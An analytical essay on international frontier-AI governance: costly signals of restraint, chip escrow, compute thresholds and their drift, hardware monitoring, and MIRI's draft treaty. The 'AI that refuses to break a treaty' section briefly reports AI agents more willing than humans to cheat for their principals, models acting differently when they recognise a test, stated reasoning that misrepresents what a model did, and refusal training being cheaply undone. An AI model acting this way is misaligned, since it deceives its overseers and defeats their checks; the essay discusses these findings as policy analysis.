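In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call trampling. One obstacle is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks enormous to a country today may look trivial once that country has become more powerful than everyone who could impose it. Another is the type shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. Even if an adversary trusts the present American government, a later one may be more aggressive, and the prospect of dominance may itself make leaders more aggressive.

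States usually back up their promises with costly signals, which are actions that would harm an insincere state too much to be worth taking. For example, a government might make a promise publicly so that breaking it would damage the government's reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, this works only if the damage is at least as large as the gain from dominance. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish a dominant state.

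Spending a lot of money just to show good faith works even less well. The cost is the same whether or not the state later keeps its word, and an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early war because it expects to dominate afterwards. It will therefore pay at least as much as a restrained state, so the adversary learns nothing from the payment.

A more promising option is a deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its commitment. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party. If the deposit were money, it would be hard to know when to return it, since the United States could attack the day after getting it back. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips instead. The chips could stay indefinitely in a country over which the United States has little control, while Americans used them remotely. If the United States attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy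 the chips. The United States might try to capture them before the host could act, but it would then have to attack two places at once. The deposit would also have to be large enough to matter to a country that AI has made far richer.

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. A state might build AI that could not design overwhelming weapons, or that would refuse to help use them even if its operators asked. It could start by writing respect for sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave. This would have some value as a public statement even if officials could get around it, but a guarantee would require several things that nobody can yet provide. The AI, and every later AI it helped to build, would have to follow the specification reliably. Adversaries would have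 to be able to check this, and to check that there was no second, secret system. Even an AI that never worked on weapons could make discoveries in ordinary scientific research that others turned into weapons.

Another proposed mechanism has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could similarly lock a state's data centres after a first strike unless other states voted against the lock. This rule would prevent the accused state from benefiting from delay, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

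### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest concede that no package of measures is likely to reassure an adversary that is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Real adversaries are less certain, which makes restraint easier to demonstrate.

Suppose a rival attacks first if p × q × L is greater than K. The chance that dominance is possible is p, and q is the chance that the leader would use it against the rival. L is what the rival would lose if that happened, and K is what it would lose by attacking. The table uses invented numbers, with K set at 20.

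| Situation | p | q | L | p × q × L | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little reassurance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Some reassurance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | No |
| Same reassurance, but dominance is certain to be possible | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Little reassurance, but the rival expects to recover in time | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 18 | No |

Cutting q from 0.6 to 0.3 removes the rival's motive to attack, even though it still sees a 30% chance that the leader would misuse its power. The leader only has to get q below 0.4, which doesn't require proving its good intentions. If dominance were certain to be possible, as in Patell and Guest's own model, the limit with these numbers would be 0.2. The last row reflects their point that adversaries may expect to catch up eventually, in which case restraint would have to last only until they did.

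The third row is the worrying one because, as AI improves, a rival may become more confident that dominance is possible, and reassurance that was enough at the start will no longer be enough. An AI agreement would therefore need stronger guarantees over time, just as the states or body giving them became harder to punish. The calculation also assumes that an attack is sure to stop the project. If it had only an even chance, the expected benefit in the first row would fall to 15 and the rival would hold back.

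### From one country's promise to a collective body's

Patell and Guest write about promises by the United States and leave agreements among several countries for later research. The power shift problem would apply fully to a collective body, perhaps even more strongly, since it would pool its members' chips and talent. The type shift problem would change, because several governments would have to turn aggressive before the body did.

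How much shared control helps depends on who can give the AI orders. Suppose five governments run a project and each has a 20% chance of turning aggressive over the next decade, independently of the others. If orders require a majority, the chance that at least three governments turn aggressive is about 6%, compared with 20% for a project run by one of them. But if any single government can direct the AI on its own, the chance that at least one of them turns aggressive is 67%. In reality the risks would not be independent, because all five governments would face the same temptation, particularly if the victim were a country outside the project.

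Escrow suits a collective body fairly well because the project could spread its data centres across its members' territory, and each host could shut down the part it held. This works only if no member or small group hosts enough chips to carry on alone. Verification should also be easier among members, who could place their own staff inside the project, than between adversaries who fear that inspectors are spies. Outsiders would get neither benefit unless the project put some of its chips in their territory and let them see what it was doing.

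Reputation would probably restrain a collective body less than it restrains a country. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, so that a president who broke a promise would face more opposition at home. An international board has no voters of its own, and each member could blame the others. National parliaments could partly make up for this if their governments needed parliamentary approval before voting to use the AI against anyone.

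### AI that refuses to break a treaty

Governments and international bodies have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse or talk to the press, and may fear prison. A body staffed mostly by AI would lose that check. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) uses the word "henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to law. It cites experiments in which machines were much more willing than humans to cheat for the people who delegated tasks to them.

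Their alternative is an AI that follows its operator's instructions except where these would breach a particular treaty. Suppose the board of a joint project told such an AI to help a friendly party win an election in a member state. The AI would find the treaty provision that protects internal affairs and consider how it could reasonably be read. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that helping would be a breach, and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

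If it worked, this would be a better safeguard than most of those above, because it wouldn't depend on outsiders being strong enough to punish the body. It could also protect promises to share the benefits of AI. Poorer countries might otherwise expect the leader to break those promises once it no longer needed those countries.

Knowing whether an AI's stated reasoning actually led to its decision is probably a bigger obstacle than getting it to understand the law. In an experiment at the 2025 Jessup competition, where students argue an invented international case, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, and models have improved considerably since then. But in experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, which come from what states do and what they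 believe to be binding. The models could explain the proper method, but questioning showed that they had done a general literature search instead.

The scheme also assumes that alignment training lasts, even though some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Members would need to know that the AI in use was the one they had inspected. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. The treaty would have to cover every agent the body used, or an official could send a forbidden task to another department.

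Even if the AI were perfectly obedient, someone would still have to decide what the treaty means. A board that could appoint the tribunal or amend the text could set its own limits, and the AI would apply whatever limits the board chose. Members could try to prevent this by making the AI's rules impossible to change, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them. Requiring most members to consent to any change seems a reasonable compromise, though it would slow urgent corrections.

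### Fear as the route to a world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks the danger starts earlier, with the fear that leads people to accept such a body. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he discussed two early twentieth-century novels in which the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, takes over the world. Neither novelist explains how, and Thiel's answer is that "the Antichrist takes over by talking about Armageddon". He argues that people could not imagine weapons that might end the world until 1945, and that if they are frightened enough, they may now accept a world state that promises peace and safety.

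Thiel also rejected the idea that such a state could leave most matters to smaller units. He called this good in theory, but said that with problems like nuclear weapons "too much of the power has to be at the top level". He suggested that to stop dangerous AI, the authorities might have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He also worried that people who disliked a world state would have nowhere else to go.

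Thiel has repeated the warning since. d'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, quotes a *New York Times* interview in which Thiel called a one-world state "another type of a bad singularity". Fortune (2026) reported that his essay in the magazine *First Things* described an Antichrist who cites dangers such as AI to justify harmonised regulation, and remarked that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. The resemblance may be relevant to Thiel's motives, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

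The argument about fear is persuasive, because a frightened public may well accept broad powers it would otherwise refuse, and emergencies are an obvious occasion for a body to exceed its mandate. The argument about keystrokes is weaker. Inspectors would need to monitor keystrokes only if people could build frontier AI on ordinary computers. As long as building it takes huge numbers of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor the chips instead.

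Thiel thinks people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon, because hardly anyone worries about a world state now. This ranking is also open to question, because without a collective body, an uncontrolled race might end in the kind of rule he fears. Rendall and colleagues note that a country with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the present system of independent states with a hierarchy.

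This reply is only as strong as the case that a lead in AI would be decisive. If rivals stay close together and nuclear deterrence holds, several powers would survive a race, and a world authority created out of fear could threaten their independence more than the race would. Thiel's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since frightened governments could hand over their powers voluntarily. But if a lead would be decisive, states that reject any shared control are betting that they, or someone they trust, will finish first.

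## Whether frontier AI can be marked off from other AI

A treaty could define frontier AI by a system's capabilities, the danger it poses, or the amount of computation used to train it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions of each kind and notes that none is generally accepted.

These definitions diverge over time. If "frontier" means the most capable systems of the day, a system leaves the category when better ones appear, although it is no less dangerous. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2030, when many ordinary firms might be able to build one like it. A treaty meant to prevent catastrophe would have to cover systems above a fixed level of danger, and inspectors would need a measurable proxy for it.

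### Why compute is the usual proxy

A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but a test for dangerous abilities has to wait until the model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that someone may have stolen the model by then. Governments can also withhold compute, because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

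How well training compute predicts capability depends on which models are compared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but for only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Even two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance. Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to which developers are in the lead, but a poor guide to whether a smaller model is safe.

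### Ways around a compute limit

One way to stay under a compute limit is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that distilling a model with 8 billion parameters took about 622 chip-hours, while training one from scratch would take an estimated 1.2 million.

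These savings depend on someone having already trained the teacher. Distillation therefore helps developers catch up with an existing model, and a ban that stopped anyone from building a dangerous teacher would prevent much of this. Under a licensing regime, a developer could still use a licensed model to teach an unlicensed one that lacked the same safeguards.

Post-training, the further training that follows the main run, can make compute a poor guide to a model's capability. Most language models once used about 100 times as much compute in the main run as in post-training. In late 2024 developers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which cut the compute needed in the main run roughly tenfold for the same performance, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5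 but outperformed it at coding and search, so a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order.

A developer can also make a model more capable by using more computation when people use it, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ with enough computation at the time of use. None of the thresholds Ansari surveyed in the EU, the United States and Britain count this computation. The gap may matter less than it seems if dangerous amounts of such computation need a large cluster of chips, which a treaty would probably cover anyway.

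### How far a threshold drifts

Better algorithms and data lower the compute needed for a given capability every year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes compute C today will take C / rᵗ after t years. If r is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁷ / 81, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after four years. A starting point of 10²⁷ FLOP is realistic for the frontier, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

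Recent estimates of r vary widely. The newest, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates into a central figure of about 2.5. However, it focuses mainly on the cost of running models, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. For training, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6. Epoch AI's estimate from February 2026 is the closest match to the figure a treaty would need. It includes post-training and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

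| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after four years (FLOP) | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| 2.5× | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6× | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.6 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 |
| 50× | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 |

The last column shows how long a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would block a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, the limit would work for two years.

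No single row deserves much trust. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy too soon to measure a long trend. The estimates also depend heavily on the averaging method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× from a weighted mean and 16× from a median.

Some evidence also suggests that small developers benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern holds at the frontier, a cap on compute would also slow the drift, because developers could no longer get the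 gains that come with scale. But that study extrapolates from very small experiments, and Mertens and colleagues found large gains among small models. Between 2023 and early 2025, the compute needed to reach a low score on their test fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

A treaty could lower its limit each year to keep pace. At the tenfold rate, the limit would fall from 10²⁷ to 10²³ FLOP in four years. If an AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a good one from 2023 can sustain, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a month takes about a million chips. Reaching 10²³ takes about a hundred, which many universities could afford. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably already above 10²³ FLOP. Even a fixed limit would cover more developers over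 time as chips get cheaper. The same report projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The falling limit would eventually apply to individuals. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would do about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. On arithmetic alone, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only that much in about five and a half years at the tenfold rate, or fourteen at Tadepalli's. Barnett (2026) works at MIRI, which wants a treaty based on controlling compute, but concedes in *The Closing Window* that such control would probably become infeasible if one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

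Barnett's remedy is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This might be feasible, since fairly few people are able to advance the frontier. But a body that began by counting chips would then be deciding which ideas scientists may pursue, and it would also want access to classified research programmes. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months, so states should treat them as part of what they are agreeing to when they sign.

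### What inspectors would have to see

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor AI chips, verify how people use them or enforce limits on them. Governments could already use cloud companies' records, electricity readings, trade data, physical inspections and export controls. A full chip registry needs more engineering but no scientific breakthrough. Meters inside chips and proofs of what a developer trained, which a treaty between rivals would need most, still require research. Ansari expects widespread use of such tools to take six to eight years or more. Over six years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a millionfold at Epoch AI's central rate.

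A chip registry would record each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Registering new chips would be fairly easy, because fewer than two dozen plants were making chips of roughly this class in 2023. Finding chips that manufacturers have already sold, or that smugglers have moved, would be harder. Trusted servers could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

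The registry would reveal how much AI computing power a state has and who owns it, including any chips held by its armed forces. Much of this computing power would be unrelated to frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A registry could hide exact addresses and confirm only that each chip was still in the declared country, but a military would still have to disclose how many chips it had.

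Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. Software can identify AI training from these records with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has shown that it works when customers disguise what they are doing. Although the records contain no code or data from customers' work, they would show a foreign inspector which companies were expanding and how busy a defence contractor was. Electricity readings are less detailed and can't distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, but they would still reveal activity at weapons laboratories.

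To protect customers' privacy, each cloud company could count chip-hours itself and report only the customers who came close to the limit. But a customer could split a training run among several companies. In one analysis that Ansari cites, a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could in theory be hidden as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. To detect this, companies would have to share their customer records, which would give up much of the privacy.

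Physical inspection is possible now, but it takes a lot of staff, can't be continuous, and would show inspectors details of a site's layout, security and customers. For chips that are supposed to be idle, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a less intrusive check: an auditor sends challenges to random chips and looks for late replies. This tells the auditor whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing.

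Active military data centres are the hardest case. Barnett warns that states may be unwilling to let inspectors track the chips inside them. As a last resort, a state could disconnect its chips and let its rivals confirm that they had no power, which would protect its secrets but leave it unable to use the chips.

On-chip metering could reveal much less, because a meter might report only the total number of operations. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a sealed case and wipes its secrets if anyone breaks in, but Ansari found no working prototype. Ansari argues that such a device need not be unbreakable if tampering leaves evidence, since even a powerful state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory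 would be more serious because it would affect every chip.

In some versions, a chip slows down or stops unless an outside authority keeps renewing its licence. The authority learns almost nothing about the hospital or army using the chip, but it can shut either of them down. On Pettit's account, that power would be domination even if every renewal arrived on time. Requiring a majority of governments to agree before cutting anyone off would help, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

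Proofs of training would let a developer show how it made a particular model. During training, the developer's chips would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used. The developer would give inspectors a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the copy but would no longer match if anyone changed the copy. Later, inspectors would choose part of the training and rerun it from one saved copy to check whether it produced the next.

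The rerun requires the real model and data, which might include trade secrets, medical records or military intelligence. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing anything else, would avoid exposing them but are too slow for training on this scale. Another option is to do the rerun on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Developers could also train inside sealed areas of their chips that produce evidence of the work done there, but when Ansari wrote, Nvidia's version of this couldn't yet cover a job spread over many chips. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so states would have to decide how much of each to give up.

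All these methods work best while frontier training happens in large clusters. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and nobody knows whether the technique can keep pace with frontier training. The scholar Mueller, whom Ansari cites, therefore goes too far for now in arguing that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. But if a dangerous model can ever be trained on a few hundred scattered chips, Mueller will be largely right, and Thiel's fear of an authority that watches every keystroke will be harder to dismiss.

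### Making a system and using it

Even a limit that inspectors could enforce might cover too much of national life, because a cap on the best general-purpose models restricts what a state can do in defence, industry, policing and public debate. A treaty couldn't simply exempt defence, because military laboratories might then train the systems it was meant to prevent.

Defenders of a narrow treaty can reply that controlling how AI is made differs from controlling how it is used. Under the regime that Barnett describes, nobody may train a model above the limit, but everyone may keep running existing models. A police force could use a model to search its files, and a ministry could decide what a model may say about the government, without the collective body seeing or approving either use. The distinction is technically workable because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips,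 while only a few are needed to run it. Inspectors could therefore watch the large training sites and leave ordinary offices alone. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

This is a good answer to the objection that a treaty would let outsiders pry into internal affairs. It is a weaker answer to the objection that they would influence those affairs, because the limit still determines the best model any army or hospital can have. That influence matters more when the international body has more discretion. If a ban applies the same published limit to everyone, the body can't use it to change one country's policing. But a body that licenses models one at a time could favour some countries over others, or refuse a model because it disliked the model's output.

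The distinction also depends on how AI works now. If more of a model's capability comes from computation at the time of use, a limit on training will constrain capability less, and there will be pressure to regulate use as well. Regulating use would be more intrusive and probably less effective between states. Of the 20 ways to govern use that Ansari examined, 15 relied on technology companies already have in production, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

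If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on training would no longer be enough. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a state could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett thinks inspectors would then have to monitor even small clusters able to run the model, many of which would belong to hospitals, police forces and private firms. States would therefore find it much easier to keep a treaty narrow if they agreed on it before such a model existed. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so states might not have long to act once such a model existed.

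## Draft treaties that ban or license frontier AI

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with notes on each. The halt it proposes would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. MIRI expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, according to its *Summary* of May 2026. It admits that governments are not ready to sign the treaty and that many of the numbers in the draft are guesses. But the draft is specific enough to show which powers states would give up under a ban, and who would hold them.

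### What the MIRI draft bans

Article I bans the development of superintelligence, along with anything that would "materially advance toward" it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test for that ability, so the working rules are based on training compute.

| Training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
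| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, access to code and data, American and Chinese approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was already below the frontier when MIRI chose it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had taken about three times as much compute. Countries could keep running the models they had, and the coalition's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Otherwise, general-purpose AI would remain roughly as capable as it was.

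The middle band affects ordinary national projects more than the ban does. Suppose Estonia wants its own language model, with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Under the MIRI draft, Estonia would have to hand over its training code, let the technical body's staff examine its data under supervision, and use only methods on an approved list. It would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Either could refuse or demand changes, and the article doesn't limit their reasons, so a Chinese inspector could hold up the model because of a diplomatic quarrel.

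On Pettit's account this is domination, and the model involved is nowhere near superintelligence. Publishing the grounds for refusal and granting a right of appeal would remove much of the problem.

### Chips and supercomputers

To enforce the training limits, members would register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so it could train Estonia's model in about six weeks without being registered. It would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit set by the main ban.

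Members would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely. The technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, and broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

The MIRI draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters, so weather services and weapons laboratories would also face continuous on-site checks. If the technical body could not be sure what a machine was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. The draft also permits a mechanism that would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips remotely. Military sites might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Even so, a treaty that places only AI training under collective control would give inspectors powers over most of a country's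 heaviest computing.

### What scientists may study and teach

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods would weaken a compute limit. It also covers methods for training on scattered machines, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

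The technical body would classify restricted research topics as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and report on it. They would have to prevent banned research, including by stopping people from funding, publishing or teaching it. OpenAI gave what an AI may say as an example of a matter for individual countries, but this arrangement would let an international body help decide what professors may teach and publish.

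The MIRI draft cites American nuclear law as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An AI treaty would raise the same constitutional question about a subject that far more people study.

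The broader the technical body makes the restrictions, the more people they affect. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier progress. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main AI hardware companies have around a million employees.

Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. A researcher's home government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. That oversight would probably discourage engineers from reporting a secret government project.

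Whistleblowers would therefore have to supply much of the information that interviews miss. Members would have to protect them from retaliation, treat their confidentiality agreements as void and offer them and their families asylum. These protections are sensible, but they also extend the treaty into employment law and immigration.

### Two governments with a veto

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would act only when its two founding members, the United States and China, both agreed. Either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them. Other powerful states could join later, but MIRI has since described the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of these two.

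The Council could also amend the treaty. An amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed on it. Other parties could make suggestions, but the Council could ignore them. The United States and China could therefore extend the reserved matters to running AI as well as training it, and every other party would be bound. The principle of conferred powers gives those parties little protection, because they would already have agreed to let two governments change the terms.

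The researchers defend this arrangement by arguing that fewer decision-makers can respond faster, and that neither country would accept a treaty it couldn't control. They add that requiring both to agree makes it harder to weaken the rules under short-term pressure. These are good reasons to give the two countries a veto over changes that affect themselves, but not to deny Brazil a vote on a change that affects Brazil.

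Under the same voting rule, the Council needs the votes of both the United States and China to order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site or to find that a member has broken the treaty, so either country could block a case against itself. Other members would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year, and could take disputes only to the Council, since the draft provides no court.

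The two leaders would rely on their own intelligence services, inspectors already stationed in data centres and the threat of force to restrain each other. Others would have much less leverage. Withholding money is one way members might keep an inspectorate within its limits, but these others couldn't do even that, because only Council members would fund the coalition's regular budget.

### Leaving the treaty

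Members may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. This wording is common in arms control treaties, but the MIRI draft adds a condition that MIRI did not readily find in earlier ones. A state must first give up or disable all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The covered clusters include supercomputers, so a country that left over a dispute about AI could lose the computers it uses for weather forecasting.

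The condition exists because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A state that could leave an AI treaty with its chips might start a dangerous training run the next day. But in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the harder it is for members to leave, the worse the terms the centre can impose on them. The Council would control both the terms and how hard it is to leave, and smaller members would have little defence against either.

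The draft's notes suggest even stronger barriers. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips, or keep important equipment in third countries. These measures would give the two countries some of the protection that escrow offers. They would help smaller states only if those states held some of the chips or switches.

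### What happens to countries that stay out

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. They would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders any other "advanced" chip. That category starts at the 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing, so it includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The body might grant permission routinely, but it could also withhold it to put pressure on a country's whole economy.

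Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many states don't recognise it as a country. The MIRI draft suggests that Taiwan could promise to follow the treaty without joining, as it does with the NPT. It already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

Article XII would allow any member to take "Protective Actions" against a state, inside or outside the treaty, that seemed to be developing superintelligence. These include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change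 a government.

These limits are stricter than they might have been, but the trigger for an attack is broad. Article II presumes that anyone who trains AI above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. About a thousand good chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month, so a company in a non-member state could expose its country to attack by training a model less capable than some that are already free to download. One member could attack alone on "credible evidence", and the Council would review the attack only afterwards. Under its voting rule, the Council couldn't condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's consent.

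The legal basis is doubtful too. Members would promise not to treat a permitted attack as aggression, but that promise can't bind the country under attack. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A Security Council resolution declaring the training run a threat to peace would give members a stronger legal basis, but Russia, France or Britain could veto it even if the United States and China agreed.

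The MIRI draft states the threat openly to deter states more effectively and to limit the threat's use. This reasoning has some merit, because states already attack weapons programmes without any such treaty. The notes cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A country outside the treaty might prefer published rules to none. The strongest objection to the draft is that such a country would still be subject to rules it had no part in making, though it never agreed to hand over any powers.

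### The authoritarian risk

MIRI's researchers concede that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", since governments could abuse centralised computing, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. The researchers suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

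Their main reply is that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world, and nobody may be able to remove them. The agreement would prevent that for now and allow time to build better institutions.

Like the reply to Thiel, this argument is only as strong as the case that a lead in AI would be decisive. The comparison also overlooks who would bear the harm. A member government would gain an official reason to question scientists and follow their careers, and a treaty that doesn't cover internal affairs could do little to stop that government from using the same powers against its critics.

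It isn't clear when these powers would end. The MIRI draft suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work. It adds that world leaders may also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first. Unemployment is normally an internal affair, and almost no country has solved it. A Council that wanted to keep its authority could cite such a condition indefinitely.

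### The earlier draft

An earlier version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives ordinary members much more power. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under this version, an International Superintelligence Agency would have an assembly in which every state had one vote. The assembly would set the budget and elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats, but no state would have a veto.

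Any member state could block an amendment by rejecting it, so Brazil could stop a change that it could not stop under the later version. But the Council could change technical definitions, including compute limits, by a majority of those voting. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes would be enough. Whether a change counted as technical or as an amendment would therefore determine whether a single state could block it, and the Council would have the first say in any dispute about that.

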